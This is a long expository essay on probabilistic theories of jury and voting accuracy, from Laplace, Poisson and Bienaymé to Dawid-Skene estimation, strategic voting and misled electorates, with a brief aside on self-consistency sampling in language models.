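He complained that Laplace's formula contains nothing about who the jurors are. It gives a conviction by seven votes to five the same chance of error whatever class of people the jurors come from, and this alone seemed to him enough to reject it. The complaint is justified for small juries, because twelve votes are too few to outweigh what the observer already knew about the jurors. If the observer knows that competence is between 0.7 and 1, with every value equally probable, the chance of error after a 7 to 5 vote falls from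 0.29 to 0.10. If it is between 0.5 and 0.6, the chance of error rises to about 0.40. The vote itself reveals little about competence. Under Laplace's formula, a 7 to 5 vote gives a probability of about 0.91 that competence is below 0.75, but it could be almost anywhere between 0.5 and 0.75.

Poisson also objected to the even prior. An accused person who reaches trial has already been arrested and indicted, so anyone would bet on guilt at even odds. This is easily corrected by multiplying the odds from Laplace's formula by the prior odds. Poisson estimated from court statistics that the prior probability of guilt was 0.64 and that jurors were right about three times in four, which gives a 0.06 chance of error after a 7 to 5 conviction. Changing only the prior, and keeping Laplace's treatment of competence, lowers the chance of error from 0.29 to 0.19. Most of the remaining gap comes from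 replacing an unknown competence with a known one.

A further argument in the same memoir concerns a different probability, an accused person's risk of being wrongly convicted by seven votes to five. Juries convicted only 7 per cent of the accused by that margin, so even if 2/7 of those convictions were mistaken, the risk was about 1 in 50. This probability applies before the votes are counted, so it is useful to a legislator but not to a prisoner whom a jury has just convicted by seven votes to five.

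### What a single vote cannot reveal

In 1838, the statistician Jules Bienaymé told the Société Philomatique that the speakers of 1835 had been wrong to draw any conclusion from the formula. In *Probabilité des jugements et des témoignages*, he points out that it assumes jurors err equally often about the guilty and the innocent. He also objects that it infers a rate from a single trial. He compares Laplace's result to textbook estimates of the proportion of white balls in a sack after drawing one ball. A reliable estimate needs many trials.

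Arithmetically, a vote of 112 to 100 amounts to 212 draws rather than one, and 100 million independent votes fix the voters' tendency to say yes to within about a hundredth of a percentage point. But the tally can't show whether that tendency leads towards the truth, because all the votes concern one question whose answer nobody has seen. If 60 per cent of a large electorate votes yes, its competence may be 0.6 and the answer yes, or its competence may be 0.4 and the answer no. More votes on the same question can't separate these two possibilities. In this sense Bienaymé was right that a vote of any size is a single trial with an unknown outcome.

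Some systems put a question to a language model several times and return the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives a rule for when to stop sampling by applying Laplace's integral to the counts of the two leading answers. Counts of 8 and 4 give Laplace's figure of 0.867, but here it is the probability that the leading answer would stay ahead of its rival if sampling continued. According to *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026), the samples estimate the model's most likely answer, which may be false. Laplace could interpret this number as the probability that the majority was right only because he had assumed that judges lean towards the truth.

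### Other priors on competence

He made that assumption because he thought a tribunal's decision would otherwise be worth no more than a lottery. Poisson grants that jurors generally tend towards the truth, but replies that infinitely many priors would represent such a tendency. Jurors can have this tendency even if competence below one half is possible and some values above one half are more probable than others.

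Poisson derives what the posterior becomes for any smooth prior when the number of voters is very large. Write φ(p) for the prior density of competence, meaning how probable the observer thought values near p before the vote, and s for the majority's vote share. Then

posterior odds = prior odds × φ(s)/φ(1 − s)

When the number of voters is very large, either the majority is right and competence is close to the majority's vote share s, or the majority is wrong and competence is close to 1 − s. Both possibilities explain the tally equally well, so only their prior probabilities can favor one over the other. The probability that the majority is right therefore depends on the vote share rather than the margin. Poisson notes that 1,000 votes to 500 and 100 to 50 give the same result, although the first would be far stronger evidence if competence were known.

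Laplace's φ is zero below ½, so the large-number formula makes any majority in a large vote certain to be right. Poisson tried to refute Laplace by arguing that if 520 jurors convict and 480 acquit, Laplace has to call guilt almost certain, which nobody would believe. He was mistaken about this tally, because the large-number formula doesn't apply to a share so close to one half in a jury of this size. Laplace's exact expression gives about a 0.10 chance that the majority is wrong. Poisson's criticism does apply to a mass vote, where Laplace's prior makes a majority of 50.1 per cent about as likely to be right as a unanimous one.

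The posterior probability that the majority is right depends heavily on how much prior weight the observer gives to reliabilities below ½. Suppose the observer thinks there is a 10% chance that voters are less reliable than a coin flip on this question, with all values between 0 and ½ equally probable, and a 90% chance that Laplace's prior is correct. If A is the posterior under Laplace's prior, the new posterior is 0.9A + 0.1(1 − A), which can never exceed 0.9.

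The other prior is φ(p) = 2p, which rises steadily from 0 to 1. It puts average competence at two thirds and gives a one in four chance that competence is below one half. Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis use it in an example where a 3 to 1 vote makes the majority right with probability 2/3. In general, the probability that the majority is right is (h + 1)/(n + 2), which is very close to the vote share when the vote is large. Someone who takes a 51 per cent majority to be 51 per cent likely to be right is reasoning as this prior requires.

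| Tally | Competence known to be 0.6 | Uniform from ½ to 1 (Laplace) | One chance in ten of being below ½ | φ(p) = 2p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 to 0 | 0.992 | 0.9999 | 0.900 | 0.929 |
| 8 to 4 | 0.835 | 0.867 | 0.793 | 0.643 |
| 112 to 100 | 0.992 | 0.794 | 0.736 | 0.528 |
| 507 to 493 | 0.997 | 0.671 | 0.637 | 0.507 |
| 50.1 to 49.9 million | over 0.9999 | over 0.9999 | 0.900 | 0.501 |

All the columns assume an even prior between the two answers. In the bottom row, the same votes give anything from near-certainty to almost nothing, depending only on what the observer believed about competence below one half. If the prior on competence were symmetrical about one half, even a unanimous vote would leave the probability at 0.5. Poisson points this out, as do Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis.

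A prior can also allow for questions of different kinds. Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis suggest a mixture in which competence has a 0.6 chance of being around 0.9, a 0.2 chance of being around 0.1 and a 0.2 chance of being around 0.5. On this prior, a 3 to 1 majority is right with probability about 0.66. Even a huge unanimous vote would raise that only to about 0.75, because the prior makes an easy question three times as likely as a misleading one.

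Poisson concluded that one decision, or a few, can't show which prior is correct, and that a calculation from a single tally rests on a hypothesis the tally can't justify. He proposed estimating the jurors' reliability from a very large number of verdicts instead.

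## Estimating reliability and the prior from many past votes

Voters who are usually right agree with one another more often than voters who are guessing. A long record of votes can therefore reveal how reliable they are, even if nobody ever learns the right answers. Laplace's *De la probabilité des témoignages*, the chapter on witnesses, ends with the simplest case. Three judges with the same competence, p, decide a large number of disputes independently. They are unanimous when all three are right or all three are wrong, so

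share of unanimous judgments = p³ + (1 − p)³

If half the judgments are unanimous, p is 0.789. A unanimous judgment is then right with probability 0.981, and a 2 to 1 judgment with probability 0.789.

The equation has another solution, p = 0.211, because judges who usually err agree just as often as judges who are usually right. If p = 0.211, 98 per cent of the unanimous judgments are wrong. Laplace rejects this solution because he thinks it natural to suppose that judges tend towards the truth. More judgments of the same kind would not help him choose between the two solutions, but a few judgments known to be right or wrong would. Confirming that one randomly chosen unanimous judgment was right would multiply the odds in favour of the larger solution by 52.

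A long record can also show that the assumptions are wrong. Three independent judges who are each right half the time will be unanimous in a quarter of cases, and any other shared level of competence makes unanimity more frequent. Three judges who were unanimous in only a fifth of their cases over a long record could not be both independent and equally competent.

### Poisson's juries

From 1825 to 1830, the French assize courts, which dealt with serious crimes, tried 42,300 people. A jury of twelve needed seven votes to convict, and juries convicted 60.9 per cent of the accused. Poisson took these figures from the government's annual returns. The returns did not list the tallies, so he worked out the frequency of 7 to 5 convictions in two ways. In 1831 a new law required eight votes, and the conviction rate fell to 53.9 per cent, which suggests that juries had been convicting about 7 per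 cent of the accused by 7 to 5. Before 1831, professional judges had to review every 7 to 5 conviction, and they reviewed 7.1 per cent of all cases.

Poisson gives every juror the same competence, p, and every accused person the same prior probability of guilt, r. A conviction is either a right verdict on a guilty person or a wrong verdict on one who is not guilty, so

conviction rate = r × P(at least 7 of 12 are right) + (1 − r) × P(at least 7 of 12 are wrong)

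rate of 7 to 5 convictions = 792 × [rp⁷(1 − p)⁵ + (1 − r)p⁵(1 − p)⁷]

where 792 is the number of ways to choose seven jurors from twelve. The conviction rate alone fits many pairs of values. Infallible jurors, for example, would convict 61 per cent of the accused if 61 per cent were guilty, but they would never split 7 to 5. By trial and error, Poisson finds that p = 0.749 and r = 0.639 satisfy both equations.

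With these values, juries vote seven to five to convict about 66 guilty people and 4 who are not guilty out of every 1,000 accused. The chance of error after such a conviction is therefore 0.06, whereas Laplace's formula of 1816 gives 0.29.

Poisson's higher prior explains part of the gap, but most of it comes from what each man knew about the jurors. Laplace had only the vote, and a 7 to 5 split suggests mediocre jurors. Poisson had evidence from thousands of other trials that jurors were right about three times in four, so he could attribute the same split to chance.

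### Cases of unequal difficulty

This explanation assumes that jurors are as reliable in the cases that divide them as in all the others. Poisson's own figures cast doubt on that. He repeated the calculation for two categories of crime:

| Cases, 1825–1830 | Conviction rate | Rate of 7 to 5 convictions | Prior | Competence | Chance of error after 7 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crimes against the person | 0.478 | 0.115 | 0.535 | 0.679 | 0.16 |
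| Crimes against property | 0.656 | 0.052 | 0.674 | 0.777 | 0.04 |
| All crimes together | 0.609 | 0.071 | 0.639 | 0.749 | 0.06 |

Crimes against the person made up 26 per cent of the accusations but about 44 per cent of the 7 to 5 convictions, so a narrow vote is a sign that the case was of the harder kind, as Laplace had supposed. Weighting the two categories by their shares of the 7 to 5 convictions gives an overall chance of error of about 0.09, compared with the 0.06 that Poisson gets by treating all crimes alike.

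Variation within each category could raise the error further. Suppose juror competence is 0.9 in 63 per cent of cases and 0.6 in the other 37 per cent, and the prior is 0.67. This mixture gives the same two rates as Poisson's model, but 17 per cent of the 7 to 5 convictions are mistaken.

The judges' reviews are evidence against such a wide spread. Between 1826 and 1830, panels of five judges reviewed 1,911 of these convictions and refused to confirm 314. If the judges were as competent as the jurors and voted independently, Poisson's model predicts about 290 refusals, and the mixture predicts more than 700. However, the judges knew that the jury had convicted, and some may have deferred to it.

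The mathematician and economist Antoine Augustin Cournot addressed the problem in a long paper in 1838 and reprinted most of it in his 1843 book, *Exposition of the Theory of Chances and Probabilities*. In the book, he recommended sorting cases into categories, though he warned that a different classification might have drawn attention to a different category. He did not use a prior probability of guilt, and he tried to study whether voters' judgments depended on one another, a possibility Poisson had ignored.

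Patterns of agreement make such a study possible. For two independent judges, let D be the share of cases in which they agree minus the share in which they disagree. It equals (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1). Three judges form three pairs, which is enough to find each judge's competence:

(2p₁ − 1)² = D₁₂ × D₁₃ ÷ D₂₃

Poisson imagines a tribunal whose judges have competences of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6. The best judge would dissent alone in 20 per cent of cases and each of the others in 24 per cent. D is 0.12 for each pair that includes the best judge and 0.04 for the remaining pair. The formula gives (2p₁ − 1)² = 0.36, so an observer who knew only the rates of dissent could recover the best judge's competence of 0.8.

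Poisson thought that the share of unanimous judgments would then provide a check on the theory. It can't, because that share is simply what remains after one subtracts the three rates of dissent from 1. With four judges there is a real check, since independence requires

D₁₂ × D₃₄ = D₁₃ × D₂₄ = D₁₄ × D₂₃

If two of the four judges copied each other, the equality would fail. But judges who all find the same cases hard can pass this test. Suppose four judges each have a competence of 0.9 in half of the cases and guess in the rest. Their average competence is 0.7 and the equality holds, but the formula gives an estimate of 0.78 for each judge.

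### What Poisson meant by "guilty"

Poisson's estimates concern whether the evidence was strong enough to justify a conviction, which he argues is the question jurors decide. He suggests that "convictable" would be a more exact word than "guilty". He defines the right verdict as the one that a court made up of everybody on the jury list would reach. Some mistaken convictions are therefore of people who committed the crime but against whom the evidence was too weak, so he treats his error rates for convictions as upper limits on the share of convicted people who were innocent.

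The prior that Poisson estimates from votes is the share of accused people who meet the voters' own standard of proof, so it changes when that standard does. In Belgium, tribunals of five judges convicted about 83 per cent of the accused in the late 1820s. Juries replaced the tribunals in 1831 and convicted about 60 per cent, although the preliminary investigations followed the same rules. Poisson proves that the prior must be higher than the conviction rate in such courts, so it was above 0.83 under the judges. He puts it at about 0.64 under the juries and attributes the fall to the jurors' demand for stronger proof.

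Poisson's equations have a second solution, a prior of 0.36 and a competence of 0.25, which also reproduces both rates exactly. Poisson rejected it for ordinary courts because he could not believe that they judged "in the reverse of common sense", but he would use values below one half for the political trials of the Revolution. He relied on what he knew of the courts to choose between the solutions, since both fit the votes equally well.

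Poisson denied that his method could give the chance of error in a known, isolated case. The 0.06 is a proportion of all 7 to 5 convictions over several years. It can serve as a probability for someone who knows only the tally of a case, but anyone who has heard the evidence has other reasons for belief. He thought that calculating a probability for one case would require a "completely precarious hypothesis", and that a different hypothesis would give a very different result.

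### The first ballots of American juries

In the 1970s, the statisticians Alan Gelfand and Herbert Solomon applied Poisson's model to the United States. American juries usually have to be unanimous, so their final votes don't show how the jurors first divided. Gelfand and Solomon therefore used the first ballots of 225 juries from Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel's study *The American Jury* (1966), as Solomon explains in *Jury Size and Jury Verdicts* (1983). They estimated a prior of 0.69 and a competence of 0.88. After adding a model of how deliberation turns first ballots into verdicts, they concluded that about 2 per cent of convictions and 6 per cent of acquittals were mistaken. For juries of six, with the same prior and competence, the figures were about 3 and 14 per cent.

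Solomon reports an almost perfect fit to the shares of convictions, acquittals and hung juries, but he and Gelfand had adjusted the deliberation model slightly to get it. The first ballots are a harder test, and the table compares them with the numbers implied by a prior of 0.69 and a competence of 0.88.

| Votes for acquittal on the first ballot | Juries observed | Juries expected |
|---|---|---|
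| None | 43 | 33 |
| 1 to 5 | 105 | 122 |
| 6 | 10 | 0.3 |
| 7 to 11 | 41 | 55 |
| 12 | 26 | 15 |

Unanimous ballots and even splits are both more common than the model predicts. There were ten even splits where the model predicts fewer than one, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. A mixture of clear and doubtful cases would produce this pattern, and so would other causes that make jurors err together. Kaye (1980) had already warned in *Mathematical Models and Legal Realities* that the model's assumptions could cause serious errors in the probabilities calculated from it.

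### Two decisions on the same case

One can avoid assumptions about individual jurors by treating the whole jury as a single voter and comparing it with another, such as the trial judge. Kalven and Zeisel asked trial judges how they would have decided more than 3,500 cases. When the jury reached a verdict, the judge agreed with it 80 per cent of the time. The National Center for State Courts found 77 per cent agreement in 290 trials in four American cities and counties in 2000 and 2001.

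Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, converts these rates into estimates of accuracy without taking the judge's opinion as the truth. If judge and jury are equally accurate and err independently, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Solving for p gives

p = ½ + ½√(2 × agreement rate − 1)

or 0.89 for the earlier study and 0.87 for the later one. (The other solutions are 0.11 and 0.13.) Spencer argues that these figures are probably too high. Judge and jury hear the same evidence, and when it misleads both of them, their shared mistake counts as agreement. If judges are also more accurate than juries by ten percentage points, the estimates for juries fall to 0.84 and 0.82.

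Gelfand and Solomon's error rates imply that about 96 or 97 per cent of verdicts were right, although their data came from the same study as Spencer's figure of 0.89. If juries were that accurate and erred independently of the judges, an agreement rate of 80 per cent would mean judges were right only about 82 per cent of the time. More likely, Gelfand and Solomon overestimated the juries' accuracy by treating twelve jurors as independent.

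In the later study, Spencer also used judges' and jurors' ratings of the strength of the evidence. He estimates that juries were right in 83 to 85 per cent of cases and that 8 to 10 per cent of the convicted defendants were not guilty, each with a standard error of 3 or 4 percentage points. The trials were not a random sample, so he does not extend these results to other courts.

Poisson had used the same idea for civil appeals. In France, royal courts of seven judges overturned 32 per cent of the decisions that reached them from tribunals of three. Poisson finds that if the judges at both levels have the same competence, it must be 0.68. A royal court is then right with probability 0.95 when it confirms a decision, but only 0.64 when it overturns one. He admits that the assumption of equal competence may be far from the truth, and a single reversal rate cannot test it. He also allows that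 competence may differ in cases that nobody appeals.

### Dawid and Skene's method

When the same people answer many questions, one can estimate each person's competence and the right answers together. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for this in 1979. According to *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (2018), it was the first to model the ability of individual workers, and researchers now use it to combine answers from online workers. The method gives each voter a "confusion matrix", a table of the probabilities of giving each answer when each answer is true. With two options, each voter has two competences, one for each true answer, and a simpler version of the method assumes they are equal.

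The calculation can start by taking the majority's answer to each question as provisionally right. It then alternates between two steps:

1. Estimate each voter's competence from how often that voter agrees with the provisional answers, and estimate the prior from how often each answer occurs.
2. Recalculate the probability of each answer from the votes, the competences and the prior, so that more reliable voters count for more.

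The new probabilities replace the provisional answers, and the steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.

*Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) proves that the method's error rate can become exponentially small, but also finds pitfalls in comparison with simple majority voting. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) identifies the key assumption, which is that votes are independent once the truth is fixed. If three voters out of five copy their answers from the same unreliable website, their constant agreement looks like competence, so the calculation will give them high weights and rate the two independent voters as unreliable.

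The method also has Laplace's problem of two solutions. Reversing every inferred answer and changing the competences to match leaves the observed votes exactly as probable as before. Starting from the majority's answers leads the calculation towards the solution in which most voters are usually right, but this relies on Laplace's assumption that they are, which the votes do not confirm.

Verified answers can remove the ambiguity. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applies the method to two language models that classified code comments. The study gives the models a prior that favours accuracy and starts the calculation from 400 classifications by people. Outside information like this is necessary when there are only two voters, because even for questions with two options, their votes supply only three independent frequencies, while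 the full model has five unknowns, which are two competences for each voter and the prior.

### A question asked once

When a group votes on a question for the first time, an observer must rely on estimates from other questions. For a small committee, the most useful estimate is the members' average competence on comparable questions, with some allowance for varying difficulty. For a mass vote, how often large majorities have been wrong is more useful, because individual voters' chance errors largely cancel.

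Suppose an electorate has voted on 50 comparable questions, later evidence has settled all of them, and the majority was right every time. If every success rate was equally probable beforehand, the probability that the next majority is right is 51/52, or about 0.98. Raising it to 0.999 would take 998 successes and no failures. A larger electorate would not reduce the number of questions needed, because each question would still test the majority only once.

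The past questions must also resemble the new one in whatever makes majorities go wrong, and if the new vote is close, the past votes should have been close too. If the new question is unlike any the electorate has faced before, the observer has to judge which past questions are comparable, and can't check that judgment using the votes on the new question.

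## Voters who lean towards one answer or are misled together

Bienaymé argued in 1838 that jurors take special care before writing "the fatal yes" on a ballot but not before writing no, because acquitting carries little risk. Their chance of making a mistake is therefore quite different for guilty and innocent defendants. Laplace's formula uses one number for both, so Bienaymé objected that it lacks at least one variable, and he made the same objection to every other formula of the kind.

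He also doubted that court statistics could supply what was missing, since there would be more unknowns than equations. Poisson's data bear him out. From two rates, of all convictions and of 7 to 5 convictions, Poisson had found two unknowns, the prior and the jurors' competence. If jurors err at one rate about the guilty and at another about the innocent, there are three unknowns, and many combinations reproduce both rates closely:

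| Chance of a guilty vote if innocent | Chance of a guilty vote if guilty | Prior | Chance of error after a 7 to 5 conviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.745 | 0.65 | 0.003 |
| 0.25 | 0.749 | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| 0.35 | 0.773 | 0.60 | 0.34 |

The middle row is Poisson's solution. The same returns are consistent with 3 in 1,000 of these convictions being mistaken, or 1 in 3. If jurors were as cautious as Bienaymé supposed, the top row is closer to the truth and Poisson's figure of 0.06 is too high.

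### The break-even share

Let p₁ be the probability that a voter says yes when yes is right, and p₀ the probability that a voter says no when no is right. For h yes votes and k no votes, the likelihood ratio in favour of yes is

p₁ʰ(1 − p₁)ᵏ ÷ (1 − p₀)ʰp₀ᵏ

List rearranges this, in the ninth theorem of his paper, to separate the margin from the rest of the tally:

likelihood ratio = (p₁/(1 − p₀))ᵐ × [p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ p₀(1 − p₀)]ᵏ

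The term in brackets is the effect of one pair of opposed votes on the odds. It equals 1 when the two competences are equal, which is why opposed votes cancelled in Condorcet's formula. Otherwise every pair shifts the odds a little. If both competences are above one half, each pair shifts the odds towards the answer that voters recognise less well, because voters disagree more often when their competence is closer to one half.

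These small shifts add up over many votes. Suppose that jurors vote guilty with probability 0.7 when the defendant is guilty and vote innocent with probability 0.6 when he is innocent. A vote of 12 to 0 for guilt multiplies the odds of guilt by 825, but a vote of 507 to 493 for guilt divides them by more than 10²⁵. If the two probabilities were swapped, the second vote would multiply the odds of guilt by more than 10³².

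There must then be some share of yes votes at which the tally favours neither answer. Setting the likelihood ratio to 1 and taking logarithms gives

break-even share = log(p₀/(1 − p₁)) ÷ [log(p₁/(1 − p₀)) + log(p₀/(1 − p₁))]

Take voters who say yes with probability 0.8 when yes is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. Each yes ballot doubles the odds in favour of yes and each no ballot divides them by three, so the break-even share is log 3 ÷ log 6, or about 61 per cent. (Eight yes ballots multiply the odds by 256 and five no ballots divide them by 243, so a vote of 8 to 5 is very nearly neutral.)

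A 55 per cent majority for yes is therefore evidence for no. Among a hundred such voters, it divides the odds in favour of yes by about 82,000. In a panel of fourteen, an 8 to 6 vote for yes has a probability of 0.032 if yes is right and 0.092 if no is right. If the two answers were equally likely before the vote, the probability that yes is right is now only 0.26. If the panel instead votes 8 to 6 for no, the probability that no is right is 0.99.

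This does not contradict the jury theorem. Both competences are above one half (0.8 and 0.6), so before the count the majority in a large group of these voters is almost certain to be right. About 80 per cent vote for yes when it is right, and about 40 per cent when it is wrong. A 55 per cent vote for yes is therefore rare in a large group either way, but it is less rare when yes is wrong. Romeijn and Atkinson state that, for any two competences above one half, the odds in favour of a majority with a fixed share of the vote rise without limit as the jury grows. That holds when the competences are equal but fails here, and later in the same paper they accept that unequal competences can make the odds favour the minority.

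The margin rule still holds in a modified form. In the example, the votes multiply the odds by 6 raised to the power h − 0.613n, which is the number of votes by which yes exceeds its break-even share. When the two competences are equal, the break-even share is one half and the formula reduces to Condorcet's.

### Which answer predicts the result better

The break-even share always lies between the two expected shares, 40 and 80 per cent in the example, and usually near their midpoint. In a large electorate, one can therefore skip most of the algebra and check whether the observed share is closer to the share expected if yes is right or the share expected if yes is wrong. Whether it is above or below 50 per cent has no special importance.

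A slight lean is enough to matter in a mass vote. If voters say yes with probability 0.53 when yes is right and 0.49 when it is wrong, the break-even share is 51 per cent. A 50.5 per cent majority for yes among a million such voters, voting independently, is then overwhelming evidence for no.

Voters may also prefer one answer whatever the truth is. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) gives the example of a signal that has a probability of 0.8 in one state of the world and 0.7 in the other. If people vote yes when they receive this signal, yes wins either way, and the break-even share is 75 per cent. The votes are still informative, because the model requires only that yes votes be more common when yes is right than when it is wrong. The paper proposes asking people to predict how others will answer. Someone who knows the two rates but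 not the truth will predict a yes share between 70 and 80 per cent. The actual share is higher than the average prediction if yes is right and lower if it is wrong.

An observer seldom knows the two rates exactly, and it would be foolish to let a million votes produce astronomical odds from a guess about them. Poisson's result for large votes extends to this case. If f₁(s) is how probable the observer thought a yes share near s would be if yes were right, and f₀(s) is the same if yes were wrong, then

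posterior odds = prior odds × f₁(s)/f₀(s)

Suppose the observer expects about 80 per cent of voters to choose yes if yes is right and about 40 per cent if it is wrong, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points in both cases. A 55 per cent vote for yes then makes the odds 7.4 to 1 in favour of no, and a 70 per cent vote makes them 55 to 1 in favour of yes. These odds are the same for a hundred thousand voters as for a hundred million.

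### Where leanings come from

Bienaymé's cautious juror requires stronger proof for one answer than for the other. Suppose each juror's impression of guilt varies by chance around 0 if the defendant is innocent and around 1 if he is guilty, with a standard deviation of 1. Jurors who vote guilty whenever their impression exceeds 0.5 are right 69 per cent of the time in both cases. If they require 0.8 instead, they vote guilty 58 per cent of the time when the defendant is guilty and 21 per cent of the time when he is innocent. The break-even share of guilty votes falls to 38 per cent, so a seven-to-five vote for acquittal nearly doubles the odds that the defendant is guilty.

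Strict standards usually reflect a fear of one kind of error. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* cites Blackstone's maxim that we should guard more carefully against convicting the innocent than against acquitting the guilty. In medicine, the greater fear is often of missing a condition that is present. List observes that many diagnostic tests are more likely to detect a condition that is present than to rule out one that is absent. Suppose a test gives a positive result for 95 per cent of patients with the condition and for 30 per cent of those without it. One positive and one negative result from independent tests then divide the odds of the condition by more than four.

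Self-interest can produce the same pattern. Suppose that a fifth of the electorate would gain from a yes result and votes yes regardless, while everyone else judges the question with a competence of 0.75. The yes share will be about 80 per cent if yes is right (20 + 60) and 40 per cent if it is wrong (20 + 20), as in the main example. A 55 per cent majority for yes counts against yes because it includes the 20 per cent who would have voted yes anyway, and the other 80 per cent, who judged the question, split 45 to 35 in favour of no.

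### Strategic votes

Voters who all want the right answer may have reason to vote against their own evidence, like the juror who votes to acquit a defendant she believes guilty. Suppose a committee of five decides by simple majority, with the same competences of 0.8 and 0.6 and an even prior. One member's evidence points to yes, which doubles the odds of yes. But her vote changes the outcome only if the other four split evenly. If they vote on their own evidence, each pair of opposing votes multiplies the odds of yes by 2/3. The odds of yes are then 2 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 8/9, so no is the more probable answer whenever her vote matters, and she does better to vote no.

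Austen-Smith and Banks (1996), in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, showed that it can be irrational in this way for everyone to vote sincerely, even when all the voters share the same aim. In the example, the problem is the voting rule. Three yes votes against two multiply the odds by only 8/9, so the committee ought to require four yes votes. Under that rule, each member would do best to vote sincerely.

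Requiring unanimity gives jurors a much stronger incentive to vote against their own evidence. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, analysed juries that convict only if every juror votes guilty. Suppose twelve jurors each have a competence of 0.7, consider guilt and innocence equally likely at the outset, and want to convict when guilt is more probable than innocence. A juror's vote matters only if the other eleven all vote guilty. If those eleven vote sincerely, their agreement is much stronger evidence than one juror's doubts, so a doubtful juror should vote guilty too. But if every doubtful juror always did so, the eleven votes would give no information about guilt. In equilibrium, where no juror can do better by changing strategy alone, doubtful jurors vote guilty about 82 per cent of the time.

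This jury convicts an innocent defendant with probability 0.21 and fails to convict a guilty one with probability 0.48. If the jurors were sincere, those probabilities would be about one in two million and 0.99. The probability of convicting an innocent defendant grows with the size of the jury, from 0.14 with three jurors to 0.23 with a very large number.

Twelve sincere guilty votes would multiply the odds of guilt by 26,000, but twelve strategic ones multiply them by only 2.5. The break-even share is exactly eleven twelfths, because a doubtful juror is indifferent between the two votes only if eleven guilty votes and their own doubt together make guilt and innocence equally likely. A 10 to 2 vote for guilt would therefore be evidence of innocence.

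Many real juries may not behave like this. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds mistrials and communication to the model, and for each finds general conditions under which sincere voting is an equilibrium. Real juries have both, so the calculation above fits a vote without discussion better than a jury trial. *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation* (McLennan, 1998) proves that whenever sincere voting would produce a jury theorem's result, some equilibrium among strategic voters also produces it. Strategic voting therefore need not make a group less accurate, but an observer who mistakes a strategic vote for a sincere one will still misinterpret the tally.

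### A misled electorate

In every case so far, yes votes have been more common when yes is right than when it is wrong. Misleading evidence seen by all the voters, for example, can reverse this. Let w be the probability of such a reversal, which changes each voter's competence from p to 1 − p. Assume again that both answers are equally probable beforehand and that voters recognise both equally well.

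If A is the posterior from Condorcet's formula, the probability that the majority is right becomes

posterior = (1 − w)A + w(1 − A)

This is the same mixture that capped the posterior at 0.9 when Laplace's prior allowed one chance in ten of competence below one half. Here the ceiling is 1 − w, as long as w is below one half. With p at 0.6, it gets there quickly:

| Chance that voters are misled (w) | Margin of 2 | Margin of 6 | Margin of 14 | Ceiling |
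|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.692 | 0.919 | 0.997 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.688 | 0.911 | 0.987 | 0.99 |
| 0.05 | 0.673 | 0.877 | 0.947 | 0.95 |
| 0.25 | 0.596 | 0.710 | 0.748 | 0.75 |

If there is a 5 per cent chance that the voters are misled, a margin of 14 votes raises the probability that the majority is right almost as high as any margin can, and the next ten million votes add less than half a percentage point.

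When the prior is uneven, the ceiling applies to the likelihood ratio, which can't exceed (1 − w)/w. If w is 0.05, the ratio is at most 19, so an answer with a prior of 0.1 can reach a posterior of at most 0.68, however many people vote for it.

At w = ½ the votes give no evidence about which answer is right. The same is true for an observer who considers every competence from 0 to 1 equally probable, because that prior is symmetrical about one half. The integrals of pʰ(1 − p)ᵏ and (1 − p)ʰpᵏ from 0 to 1 are equal, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and an observer who starts with even odds between the two answers still has even odds after a unanimous vote of a hundred million.

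A fixed w also leaves out the evidence that the vote share gives about whether voters have been misled. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, imagine voters whose competence is 0.99 on easy questions and 0.49 on difficult ones, with each kind equally common. Their average competence is 0.74, yet a very large group of them is right only about half the time, because it almost always gets the difficult questions wrong. An observer who knew these figures could be almost certain after the count that a majority of about 99 per cent was right and that one of about 51 per cent was wrong.

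Few real cases are so simple. In another of their examples, competence on a question may be 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 or 0, with probabilities of 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. A very large group is right when competence exceeds one half, which happens on 65 per cent of questions. After a 60 per cent majority, competence must be 0.6 or 0.4, so the probability that the majority is right is 0.35/0.55, or 0.64. The probability is 0.67 after either an 80 per cent majority or a unanimous vote.

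### Arguments about competence above one half

Laplace and Poisson relied on their general opinion of judges and jurors to rule out accuracies below one half. A more formal argument is that a voter who knew she was wrong more than half the time could improve by voting for the answer she disbelieved, so a rational voter's accuracy should never remain below one half.

Romaniega Sancho (2021), in *On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, replies that before reversing her vote, a voter would have to know that her competence was below one half and be willing to vote against her own opinion. Real voters are unlikely to meet either condition. Experiments usually find that people overestimate how often they are right, and a voter who suspected that she was usually wrong could still find another reason to vote as she wished. Even if the argument for reversing votes succeeded, it would only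 show that a voter is right more often than not over many questions. People misled by a particular question cannot tell it from any other, so they would have no reason to reverse their votes on it.

Dietrich and Spiekermann defend a weaker assumption, that voters meet easy questions more often than misleading ones. More exactly, voters' competence is at least as likely to be a given amount above one half as the same amount below it. This is reasonable for people who know something about the subject. But it allows any w up to one half, so by itself it does not raise the ceiling above 0.5.

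Romaniega Sancho also asks how probable the jury theorem's conclusion is before there is any evidence about the voters. The model draws each voter's competence independently from a distribution whose mean is one half. The probability that the majority is right then almost surely does not approach 1 as the electorate grows. If competences are spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, the good and bad voters nearly balance, and the typical advantage to one side among n voters is about 0.3√n votes. Chance variation in the count is about 0.4√n votes, so it can easily exceed that advantage. In roughly two out of three such electorates, whatever their size, the majority has between a 0.24 and a 0.76 chance of being right.

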